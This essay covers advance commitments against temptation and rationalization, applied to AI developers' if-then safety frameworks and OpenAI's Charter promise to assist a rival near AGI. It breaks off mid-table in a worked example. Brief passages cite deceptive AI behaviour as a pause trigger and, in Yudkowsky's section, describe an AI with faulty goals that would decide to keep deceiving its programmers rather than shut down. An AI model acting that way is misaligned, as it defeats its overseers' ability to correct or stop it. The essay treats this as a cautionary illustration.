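# Advance commitments as a check on later rationalization, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

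## What an advance commitment is and what it guards against

An advance commitment, or precommitment, is a decision about what to do if a stated condition occurs. Unlike an ordinary decision, it is made before there is any incentive to break it. Smokers make such decisions about cigarettes, savers about their pay, and medical researchers about when to end a trial. Since late 2023, several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have made them about their own future products.

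OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a commitment in its Preparedness Framework. As quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the framework graded models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four categories of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. OpenAI would therefore have to stop work on a model if no safeguard could bring down a "critical" score. In 2024 even the best models seemed far from such a score, so the promise did little to restrict OpenAI's work at the time.

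The "critical" score is the trigger, the condition that makes the commitment apply. The adjudicator is whoever decides whether that condition has been met, which under a voluntary framework is largely the company itself. A stopping rule sets in advance when an activity must end. For example, a medical team may decide before its first patient what result would end the trial. A red line rules out an action or outcome regardless of later arguments, such as a recovering gambler's refusal to enter a casino for any reason. An escape clause is a written exception that allows an actor to set the commitment aside under stated conditions. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests one that might let AI developers stop complying if someone outside the system came close to building more capable models than theirs.

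Under Google DeepMind's framework of the same period, if a model reached the test thresholds before the safeguards were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The words after "or" would allow the company to keep its promise without halting anything.

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a commitment or makes breaking it impossible. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) ranks such devices from hard to soft. A savings account is a hard device if the saver forfeits the interest after missing a monthly instalment. A separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because a saver who spends the money on something else suffers only guilt. By that measure, a policy that a company writes, publishes and can rewrite is a fairly soft device, because the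 company may lose some trust by breaking it but faces no fixed penalty.

Even a sincere promise can later go wrong in at least three ways. The actor's preferences may change, so that it knowingly prefers to break its word (temptation). Its beliefs may shift to suit its interests, so that it sincerely concludes that the promise does not apply (rationalization). Or it may fully intend to keep the promise while others doubt that it will (credibility). Much of the disagreement about advance commitments arises because people have different problems in mind.

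### Temptation and time inconsistency

The formal study of temptation begins with the economist R. H. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which describes a consumer who makes the best plan for using up a fixed stock over some period. Strotz left out all uncertainty, so the consumer's means and future desires turn out exactly as he expected. Strotz found that the consumer generally won't follow the plan if he is free to reconsider it, because the weight he gives to a pleasure depends on how far off it is, and each pleasure gets closer as time passes.

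Suppose a person gives full weight to a pleasure today, half weight to one tomorrow and 45 per cent to one the day after. On Monday she compares a treat worth 10 on Tuesday with a treat worth 15 on Wednesday. They count for 5 and 6.75, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday the same treats count for 10 and 7.5, so she takes the first, though she has learned nothing new and made no arithmetic error. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan a person thinks best today is no longer the one she prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Strotz proved that it disappears only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with every equal step of delay, so that a delay of *t* carries a weight of *k* to the power *t*. With weights of 1, a half and a quarter, she would choose the Tuesday treat on both days.

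According to Strotz, a person who sees this coming has two options. One is precommitment, which means closing off the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. His examples included Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which lost him interest. The other option, which he called consistent planning, is to give up on the ideal plan and choose the best plan one will actually follow. For an organisation, consistent planning would mean promising only what it expects to do anyway.

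He wrote that regret is to be expected, since a precommitment that nobody later wished to escape would have had no purpose. Wanting to be free of a promise is therefore no evidence that the promise was a mistake. He also asked why people do not bind themselves more often, and answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which gives them a reason to keep their options open.

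Strotz opened his article with lines from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made the scene the standard image of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he separated people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. He noted that some things can be either, such as anger, which people bind themselves against but also commit themselves to in order to get their way.

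The story of Ulysses makes clear that his earlier self is right and his later self, tied to the mast, is bewitched. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, asks how the shipmates could know which of the two to trust. Bryan and colleagues discuss the same problem using a runner called Rachel who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract helps her only if the penalty is large enough to keep her running and the run is worth the effort. If the penalty is too small, she walks and loses the money, and if the run is not worth the effort, an effective penalty harms her by keeping her running.

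They think it natural to suppose that Rachel is better informed on the road than at the start, because on the road she can feel the pain, while at the start she may be relying on a faded memory of it. An observer who sees only her two choices cannot tell which is the mistake. Some economists accept both as right in their circumstances and count the contract as a gain because she chose it first. Others call one of the choices a mistake and then have to say which. The argument for keeping discretion starts from this uncertainty about which choice is wrong.

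### Rationalization

If Rachel walks away, she knows she is breaking her commitment, but a person who rationalizes doesn't notice any breach. Such a person builds a sincere-seeming justification for a conclusion that her interests already favour.

The standard account of how this happens is psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of experiments, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach that conclusion only if they can assemble the evidence for it. But their search for evidence is biased. They recall the facts and rules that help and overlook others they also know, without realising that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if their interests were different.

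In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. This suggests that personal stakes mattered more than prior opinions about coffee. Kunda also reviews a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies that reached opposite conclusions by different methods. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked, and raised respectable objections such as small samples, poor selection and missing controls. But participants who had read only one study, and had not yet seen a list of criticisms, moved towards its conclusion whatever their starting view.

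Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people rate themselves above average more readily on traits with a vague meaning than on traits with a clear one, and that the effect shrinks when the experimenter supplies a specific definition. Defining a trigger's terms beforehand likewise leaves less room for later rationalization, though it doesn't eliminate it.

In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who were told they would have to justify their judgments to others were less biased if they learned this before seeing the information, but not if they learned it afterwards. The participants had no stake in any particular answer, so the finding may not carry over to people who do. Kunda also cites evidence that people can be biased even while examining an argument in depth, so careful thought is not enough to prevent bias.

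She reviewed experiments on individuals, and concedes that prior beliefs could explain a number of the results, although the few researchers who tried to control for them found much the same thing. Applying her account to a company is an inference, but it is easy to see how it would apply to a developer testing its model for a dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes two reasonable doubts about any such test: a model that fails may succeed with different prompts or better tools, and a model that passes may only have memorised similar tasks. A developer with a product to launch will probably find the second doubt more persuasive.

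### Credibility

Credibility depends on whether other people believe a commitment. Bryan and colleagues deliberately exclude arrangements with a strategic purpose towards others from their definition of a commitment device. One example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which commits Russia to destroy everything if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons. Its builders wanted to deter an attack, not to overcome their own weakness of will. A central bank that promises low inflation also needs the public to believe it.

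In public life, the strategic motive may be the usual one. Elster reports that he changed his mind about constitutions after the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the ears of his rowers. Seip's remark is relevant when a company promises restraint while urging its rivals to do the same.

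### Which commitment answers which problem

An actor that gives in to temptation knows what it promised and knows when it is breaking its word. A penalty for breaking the promise, or removing the option to break it, is therefore enough to guard against temptation, and the actor can often judge for itself whether it has kept its word.

The same penalty does little against rationalization, because someone who sincerely believes the trigger hasn't been met sees no breach and expects no fine. A heavy fine may even make things worse by strengthening the motive to conclude that there was no breach. It helps to define the trigger narrowly before the evidence comes in, and to have someone with no stake in the answer decide whether it has been met. Escape clauses need the same precautions, since a loose exception gives a motivated reader another way to justify not complying.

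A commitment is credible to others only if they know about it, can check whether the actor is keeping it, and have reason to think that breaking it would hurt the actor. A private vow may help a person stay off cigarettes, but it will not persuade a competitor to slow down. Even a promise that is credible in this way can leave its maker free to argue that the conditions that trigger it have not been met.

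### If-then commitments and why AI developers made them

Most of the promises AI developers have made about dangerous models are if-then commitments: if a model has a given capability, the developer will have given safeguards in place, and will delay if it does not. The Carnegie Endowment paper, which calls the trigger a "tripwire", works through an example about weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model had this ability could offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer could do neither,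 it should not even keep the model. Because tests are imperfect, the commitment can take effect earlier, when the model seems close to having the ability.

Advance commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the condition. Those who expect the ability soon get safeguards soon, and those who never expect it give up little beyond the cost of testing. This agreement depends on nobody knowing yet whether the condition will be met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to reach a similar agreement after the event. It asks what conditions a sensible person would have named in 2020 as grounds for a pause, offers deceptive behaviour by AI systems as one, and argues that developers should now stop because the conditions have been met or nearly met. The exercise is a fair check on whether standards have drifted, but it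 is not an advance commitment, because whoever writes the list already knows what happened.

AI developers had reason to settle such matters early. The expected gains from a more capable model are large, and the Carnegie Endowment paper warns against expecting voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards them. A developer that holds back alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. The danger is uncertain, so the evidence will probably be open to argument when a developer has to decide. OpenAI had made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. There are roughly four views on what such promises should do: bind developers firmly,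 leave them discretion, state the exceptions in advance, or leave enforcement to outsiders.

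## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In the section on long-term safety, OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. It therefore commits that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger.

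The clause was meant to reduce the pressure to skimp on testing. A developer with a competitor close behind could lose its lead if it delayed by a few months. If the competitor withdraws and offers help, the leader can take the time to test. OpenAI could make such an offer more easily than an ordinary company because its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It wrote in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this.

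Under a separate heading, however, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not be enough. Its staff therefore had to try to win the race while being ready to drop out if a suitable rival was about to win. These aims are compatible only if people inside the company can recognise when to switch, so it matters a great deal how OpenAI worded the condition for switching.

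### The wording

The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned". The term most likely describes a project that shares OpenAI's stated aims, such as using AGI for the benefit of all and not letting it concentrate power unduly. Most AI developers profess similar aims, so the term excludes few of them unless OpenAI decides that a competitor is insincere. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so on a literal reading OpenAI would have to help a developer that worries about safety but can't control what it builds. "Project" could mean a company, a university or a government programme.

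To apply the Charter's definition of AGI, someone also has to decide how much autonomy makes a system "highly" autonomous, and whether "most economically valuable work" means most jobs, most hours worked or most of the wages paid. Closeness to AGI is even harder to assess, because nobody knows how much work remains. The example trigger instead uses a probability over a fixed period, which is an improvement because forecasters can at least estimate it and debate their estimates. But OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" of this kind, so the clause would not automatically take effect if a rival met the example condition.

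"Success" could mean that the rival builds AGI at all or that it builds AGI first, and the difference is large when several developers are close together. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, that the chance of at least one of the three building it is 75 per cent, and that each is equally likely to be first. Both rivals meet the condition if success means building AGI at all, but neither does if it means building AGI first, because each has only a 25 per cent chance of that.

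If success means being first, two projects can't both have a better-than-even chance of it. OpenAI would then never have to choose between rivals, but the clause would apply only when one competitor was more likely to win than everyone else combined. It would never apply in a close race, which is what OpenAI said it feared.

The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. Suppose a rival reaches the better-than-even mark in March and OpenAI reaches it in June, but OpenAI's programme is faster and OpenAI now expects to finish first. OpenAI owes the rival its help if the words refer to who came close first, but not if they refer to who will finish first.

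It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. To stop competing could mean ending all work on more capable models, or only dropping out of the race for AGI while still selling ChatGPT. Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff, money and computing power. The technology newsletter Tech Brew describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival, which is more than the text promises. The clause's common nickname, "merge and assist", is also misleading, because the Charter doesn't mention a merger.

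OpenAI planned to settle these questions with the other project once the occasion arose, which is when OpenAI would have the most to lose. The clause commits the company in advance to stop competing and start assisting, but doesn't specify how much it should give up.

### What the clause leaves out

By default OpenAI decides whether its own promise applies, and the clause does not specify whether that means the board, the chief executive or the staff. The decision depends on a competitor's progress, much of which the competitor keeps secret. Most if-then commitments instead concern a developer's own model, which the developer can test as often as it likes. The competitor may also have a motive to exaggerate, because if it convinced OpenAI that it was close to AGI, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it.

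The Charter also gives no procedure for applying the clause. Nobody has to review each year whether the trigger has been met or record an answer, so OpenAI could go on indefinitely without considering the question. Even if it decided that the trigger had been met, it would have no deadline for reaching an agreement and could keep competing while it negotiated. The Charter sets no penalty for failing to act, which makes the clause a very soft commitment device.

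The clause is also written for a single rival. If two qualifying companies were racing each other, helping one might pressure the other to cut corners to keep up, and helping both might speed up the race. OpenAI would avoid these problems if it stopped competing without helping anyone, but it would then keep only half of the promise.

Some of this vagueness was reasonable in 2018. OpenAI acknowledged in the Charter that the timeline to AGI was uncertain, and it could not have known who its competitors would be or what evidence of their progress would look like. A precise trigger might have referred to tests that soon became irrelevant. But OpenAI could have named an adjudicator and set a review date without knowing how anyone would build AGI.

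### The dispute over Microsoft's investment

Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, was one of the clause's strongest supporters. According to Tech Brew's summary of his notes, he argued for including the clause in the Charter. It was also his top safety demand in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft and becoming a "capped profit" company.

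Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described what followed in the *New Yorker*, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, a ranked list of demands with keeping the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

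The account should be treated with some caution because it seems to rest largely on the notes and memories of a man who now runs a competitor, but it is still the best available evidence of how anyone inside OpenAI understood the promise. Amodei's figure of eighty per cent makes sense only if he thought that the clause was most of what mattered in the Charter, and that OpenAI would carry it out by merging. Judged by the wording alone, the loss was smaller, because a veto on mergers would still have left OpenAI free to stop competing and to lend a rival its researchers or computers. But if the account is right, then little more than a year after publishing the Charter, OpenAI had given an investor the power to block the most thorough way of keeping its promise.

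### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman on a Friday and approached Anthropic within days. Reuters, in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), cited two people briefed on the matter who said the directors had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and potentially merging the companies, and that he had declined both. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, reported for The Information that the approach was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job, and that it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to any serious discussion.

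Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a member of the board in 2023, testified under oath about the talks in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, he said that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea, and that the talks collapsed over "practical obstacles". He also recalled that the other directors supported a merger much more than he did, Helen Toner most of all. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner replied publicly that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic, and that he was wrong about the other directors' support.

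A merger would have produced much of what the clause describes, because OpenAI would have stopped competing with a developer known for its concern about safety and put its resources into the joint company. But the reported motive was to find a new chief executive. For the clause to apply, the directors would have had to conclude that Anthropic was close to AGI and likely to reach it first. None of them appears to have said so publicly, and neither the news reports nor the accounts of Sutskever's testimony connect the merger proposal to the clause. The Charter may have made a merger with a rival easier to contemplate, but that is speculation.

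Amodei turned the proposal down, and a promise to assist can achieve little if the other side doesn't want help. The board also failed to make Altman's removal last. Within a week he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A future board that decided to hand OpenAI's work to a competitor would probably meet at least as much resistance from staff and investors.

### "Our principles"

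On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), under Altman's name. It lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It leaves out the assist clause and doesn't mention the Charter.

The nearest equivalent to the clause comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it could lead OpenAI to hold back even while it was ahead. It is weaker in most other respects. Altman presents it as an expectation, not a commitment, and doesn't say what would trigger it. He also describes developers solving a problem together and then carrying on, whereas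 the clause would have one developer withdraw in favour of another. The change resembles what Strotz called consistent planning, which means settling for a plan that one will actually follow.

On adaptability, Altman argues that because the future is unpredictable, OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing in full. He now considers that worry misplaced, though he credits it with leading the company to release models step by step. Altman might see the assist clause as another early precaution that is no longer needed, but he doesn't say so. He promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If he left the clause out because OpenAI no longer intends to follow it, that promise requires him to explain the change, and he doesn't.

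Omitting the clause from the new document did not repeal it. Six months earlier, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI had agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring, lists the Charter, including the promise to stop and assist, among the commitments that survived. A copy of the Charter page from 16 August 2026 still contained the whole clause, so OpenAI had two statements of its principles on its website, and only the older one included the promise.

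### The argument that the trigger had been met

In March 2026 M. Lumiste argued in a blog post, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, that OpenAI's promise already applied. According to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev, Altman's public forecasts had shortened until they put AGI roughly two years away, the same period as in the Charter's example, and chatbot rankings placed OpenAI's GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. Lumiste concluded that OpenAI should therefore stop competing and start assisting another project.

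The argument is strongest on timing, because it relies on what OpenAI's leaders have said. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shares Altman's confidence. In an interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", though he gave no date. Given such statements, OpenAI cannot easily maintain that AGI is too distant for the clause to matter.

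The inference from AGI being near to a particular rival being about to build it is much weaker. Altman's forecasts are about when anyone will build AGI, and he may well expect OpenAI to do it. In the invented example above, there was a 75 per cent chance that somebody would build AGI within two years, but each rival had only a 25 per cent chance of being first. Lumiste's argument would need an estimate for Anthropic or Google specifically, which a forecast about the whole field doesn't provide.

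A chatbot ranking isn't enough to judge how close a company is to AGI, because that also depends on the company's unreleased models, computing power and research ideas. A ranking compares only released models, on whatever tasks or votes it uses. Rankings also change quickly and may disagree. In September 2026 OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had the top score on the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on 7 September with 53 points each, but by the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only on 22 September.

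If the top place on such an index triggered the duty to stop competing, the duty could start and end within weeks. But OpenAI's recovery after March doesn't prove that Lumiste was wrong in March, because the company regained ground by continuing to compete, which it would have stopped doing if the trigger had been met. The Charter gives no guidance on whether OpenAI may keep racing in the hope of catching up.

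OpenAI may also sincerely believe that it leads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as the smartest and most aligned in the world. This is advertising, but if the company's leaders believe it, they can answer every part of the clause by saying that no one is ahead of them or more careful. Dunning and his colleagues found that people rate themselves more generously on vaguely defined traits, and "closest to AGI" is a very vague one.

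OpenAI could also reply that neither rival is value-aligned. Altman writes in "Our principles" that it would be much worse for a small handful of companies to control superintelligence than for power to be decentralised. OpenAI could use that view to disqualify a competitor that kept its best models to itself, however careful the competitor was. Critics could respond that OpenAI also restricts access to some of its models' abilities, and the wording of the promise would not settle the dispute.

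On balance, Lumiste did not show that the trigger had been met, because the rankings are too weak to support that claim. But the replies don't show that it hadn't been met either, and OpenAI could give most of them in almost any circumstances. A company that had weighed the evidence fairly and one that was rationalizing could both reject the argument on these grounds, and an outsider would have no way to tell which was which.

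### Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that Greg Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to The Next Web, he told reporters, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Gizmodo quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

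Brockman stopped short of formally declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was making an official declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, whose AGI provision appears to have ended in April. But the term still matters in practice because the Charter's assist clause depends on it.

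Others were more cautious than Brockman, who had pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. According to Information Age, the foundation called the model meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the same publication that the benchmark covers only part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for AGI. The Next Web says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while the Charter's definition concerns economically valuable work. A model could pass a hard reasoning test and still make too many mistakes to do most people's jobs.

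If Astra is AGI in the Charter's sense, no rival can now build AGI before OpenAI does. On the most natural reading, the clause then no longer applies, and OpenAI never had to keep its promise. The danger that the clause addressed would remain, however. With Anthropic's models so close behind, OpenAI would have won by running the kind of late-stage race that it wrote the clause to avoid. An objector could also point to the ambiguity in "before we do" and argue that some rival came close earlier, but proving this would require a history of each company's private progress.

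If Astra is very near AGI but falls short of it, the clause matters more than it ever has, because competing models with similar scores must also be near AGI, and one of their makers could still build it first. Brockman's confidence would then support Lumiste's premise about timing, but it would not show that OpenAI is behind.

OpenAI has to stop competing only if it concludes both that AGI is near and that a suitable rival will probably build it first. It can therefore avoid the obligation by deciding that AGI is still far off, that OpenAI is ahead, or that OpenAI has already built it. The Charter defines AGI so loosely that the same evidence could support any of these conclusions. There is no sign that Brockman was thinking about the clause when he spoke, and he had more obvious reasons to praise a new product. But he has a large stake in OpenAI's success, and the Charter as written lets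 OpenAI decide whether AGI has arrived.

### Whether OpenAI has ever invoked the clause

OpenAI has no known public record of invoking the clause, which is fairly good evidence that it hasn't done so. Invoking it quietly would be difficult, because OpenAI would have to reach an agreement with another developer, give up some of its own work and move staff, money or computing power to a competitor, and its investors and employees would notice. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a release in 2026 because of how its own models behaved, not because a rival was ahead.

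It is much weaker evidence that nobody ever considered it. The directors could have discussed the trigger and decided that it hadn't been met, and the Charter would not have required them to tell anyone. Amodei evidently took the clause seriously in 2019, and the board was at least willing to talk about a merger in 2023. But insiders told Tech Brew that the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. If they are right, OpenAI may have stopped asking whether the trigger has been met, but establishing that would take board records or further testimony.

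## The case for binding oneself firmly

OpenAI's possible answers to Lumiste would have sounded just as respectable if a rival really had been about to build AGI. People who favour firm commitments think this is usually the case, because someone who wants to escape a promise can generally find a good argument for breaking it. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that she should break it. They conclude that she should decide beforehand which arguments she won't act on, and keep to that decision even if she later finds one of them convincing.

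### Personal rules and bright lines

Part of the case comes from research on addiction. *Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie, 2001) describes a person as a population of competing interests that bargain with each other over time. These interests conflict because people discount hyperbolically: a reward loses most of its value over the first short delay and much less over later ones. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing the book, stresses that the will in Ainslie's account is the bargaining itself, not a separate organ that enforces the result.

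According to Ainslie, the bargain can hold because each choice sets a precedent. Suppose, with invented figures, that every Friday a man can have a pleasure worth 10 at once or one worth 18 on Saturday, and that he divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. This Friday he compares 10 with 9 and takes the smaller pleasure. But if he expects whatever he chooses today to decide his choices on the next two Fridays as well, he compares totals of about 11.9 and 12.1, and he waits. The later Fridays tip the totals towards waiting because one extra day reduces a pleasure's value only slightly when it is already a week or more away.

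He can still cheat by calling this Friday an exception, which lets him have the treat without expecting to give in next week. Ainslie's remedy is a bright line, a boundary that leaves little room to argue about whether an action crosses it. An alcoholic can use the line between drinking and not drinking at all, but a dieter has to eat something, so any limit she chooses is easier to dispute.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004) add in *Willpower and Personal Rules* that people can monitor themselves only as well as they remember and explain their own conduct, and that they distort their memories and explanations when it suits them. If the man remembers last Friday's lapse as a justified exception, he won't treat it as a warning. A company could make such distortion harder by recording each exception and the reason for it at the time.

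In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might sensibly take five, since at 95 per cent of his original pacifism he would still be harmless. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism and is comfortable with 90 per cent. If this continues, he ends up a murderer. Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear at the start to take only five, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more.

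The limit works best at a Schelling point, a place that stands out enough for people to settle on it. Alexander gives the example of a man who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. Ten more minutes will always seem worth it, at midnight and again at 12:10. He can stop if he sees the alternative to stopping at midnight as playing all night.

Strotz's consumer changes his mind only because time passes, whereas each pill changes the person who decides about the next one. An AI developer could change in a similar way. If it released one model in breach of its own rule, it might hire staff and raise money on the assumption that it would release the next one too, which would make the next breach harder to refuse.

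### Reasons not to act on reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the idea of ruling out arguments precise. Most reasons count for or against an action, but an "exclusionary reason" is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann hears late one evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is exhausted after a difficult day, so she refuses without deciding whether the investment is sound. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment, rather than a fault in the investment that she weighs against the likely profit.

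Raz thinks that promises and decisions work much the same way. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house shouldn't keep weighing the promise against more pleasant ways to spend the day. But the promise may rule out considering their own convenience without ruling out considering a medical emergency. A commitment can therefore be firm without being absolute, if whoever makes it is clear about which considerations it rules out. An AI developer could refuse to consider lost revenue but still be willing to act if it discovered that a test was faulty.

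Ann may think about the investment, as long as she doesn't act on her conclusions. The philosopher Richard Holton considers even the thinking risky. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Weakness of will, in his account, is giving up a resolution too readily. A weak-willed person needn't act against her judgment, because temptation often changes her judgment first. A smoker who considers whether one cigarette would hurt may sincerely conclude that it wouldn't. Holton therefore argues that willpower consists largely in not reconsidering one's resolutions.

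He thinks it is reasonable to reconsider if the original reasons no longer hold or if circumstances differ in some important way from what the person expected, but usually unreasonable if only the expected temptation has arrived. A developer that promises to pause should expect rivals to gain on it during the pause, so by this test their progress alone is a poor reason to reconsider. Rewriting a rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, is also a form of reconsideration, so the same test applies.

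### Distrust of one's own conclusions

Holton's smoker changes her mind because of a craving. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended the argument to people who believe they are acting for the good of others. He suggests that humans may have evolved to seek power in the sincere belief that they will use it for the benefit of the tribe, and then to benefit themselves once they have it. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's feeling that everyone would gain from her taking charge is weak evidence that they would, because she would probably have the feeling either way.

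His proposed rule is that, for the good of the tribe, one should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. This sounds contradictory, but he decided against the milder wording "even when it seems like it would" because he expected people to reply that in their case it didn't merely seem that way. An AI developer might similarly reason that it should build AGI first because it is more careful than its rivals.

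Yudkowsky used the term "ethical injunction" for a rule that a person keeps even after calculating that she should break it. His example was an unfinished AI whose programmers might have got its goals wrong. They would want it to shut down automatically if it ever concluded that it should deceive them. If it reconsidered first and its goals were faulty, it would probably decide to carry on.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related argument in his 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*. He asks how easily someone could abuse a given style of reasoning to defend what she had already decided for other reasons, since a style that can justify any conclusion gives no real support to a particular one. He recommends holding principles that override clever reasoning and avoiding incentives that distort it. For people who want to work on AI safety, he turns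 both recommendations into a simple rule against joining a company that speeds up progress towards fully autonomous frontier AI.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much distrust is appropriate. Suppose a company has a rule, and breaking it would be right on 20 of every 100 occasions when it applies. Wrongly breaking the rule does 10 units of harm, wrongly keeping it does 5, and a correct decision does none. The company has an interest in breaking the rule, and finds a persuasive case for doing so on 90 per cent of the occasions when breaking it is right and 60 per cent of those when breaking it is wrong. A disinterested judge also finds one 90 per cent of the time when breaking it is right, but only 10 per cent of the time when breaking it is wrong.

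| | Interested company | Disinterested judge |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive cases on the 20 occasions when breaking is right | 18 | 18 |
| Persuasive cases on the 80 occasions when breaking is wrong | 48 | 8 |
| Chance that breaking is right, given a persuasive case | 27% | 69% |
| Average cost of following the argument | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Average cost of always keeping the rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |

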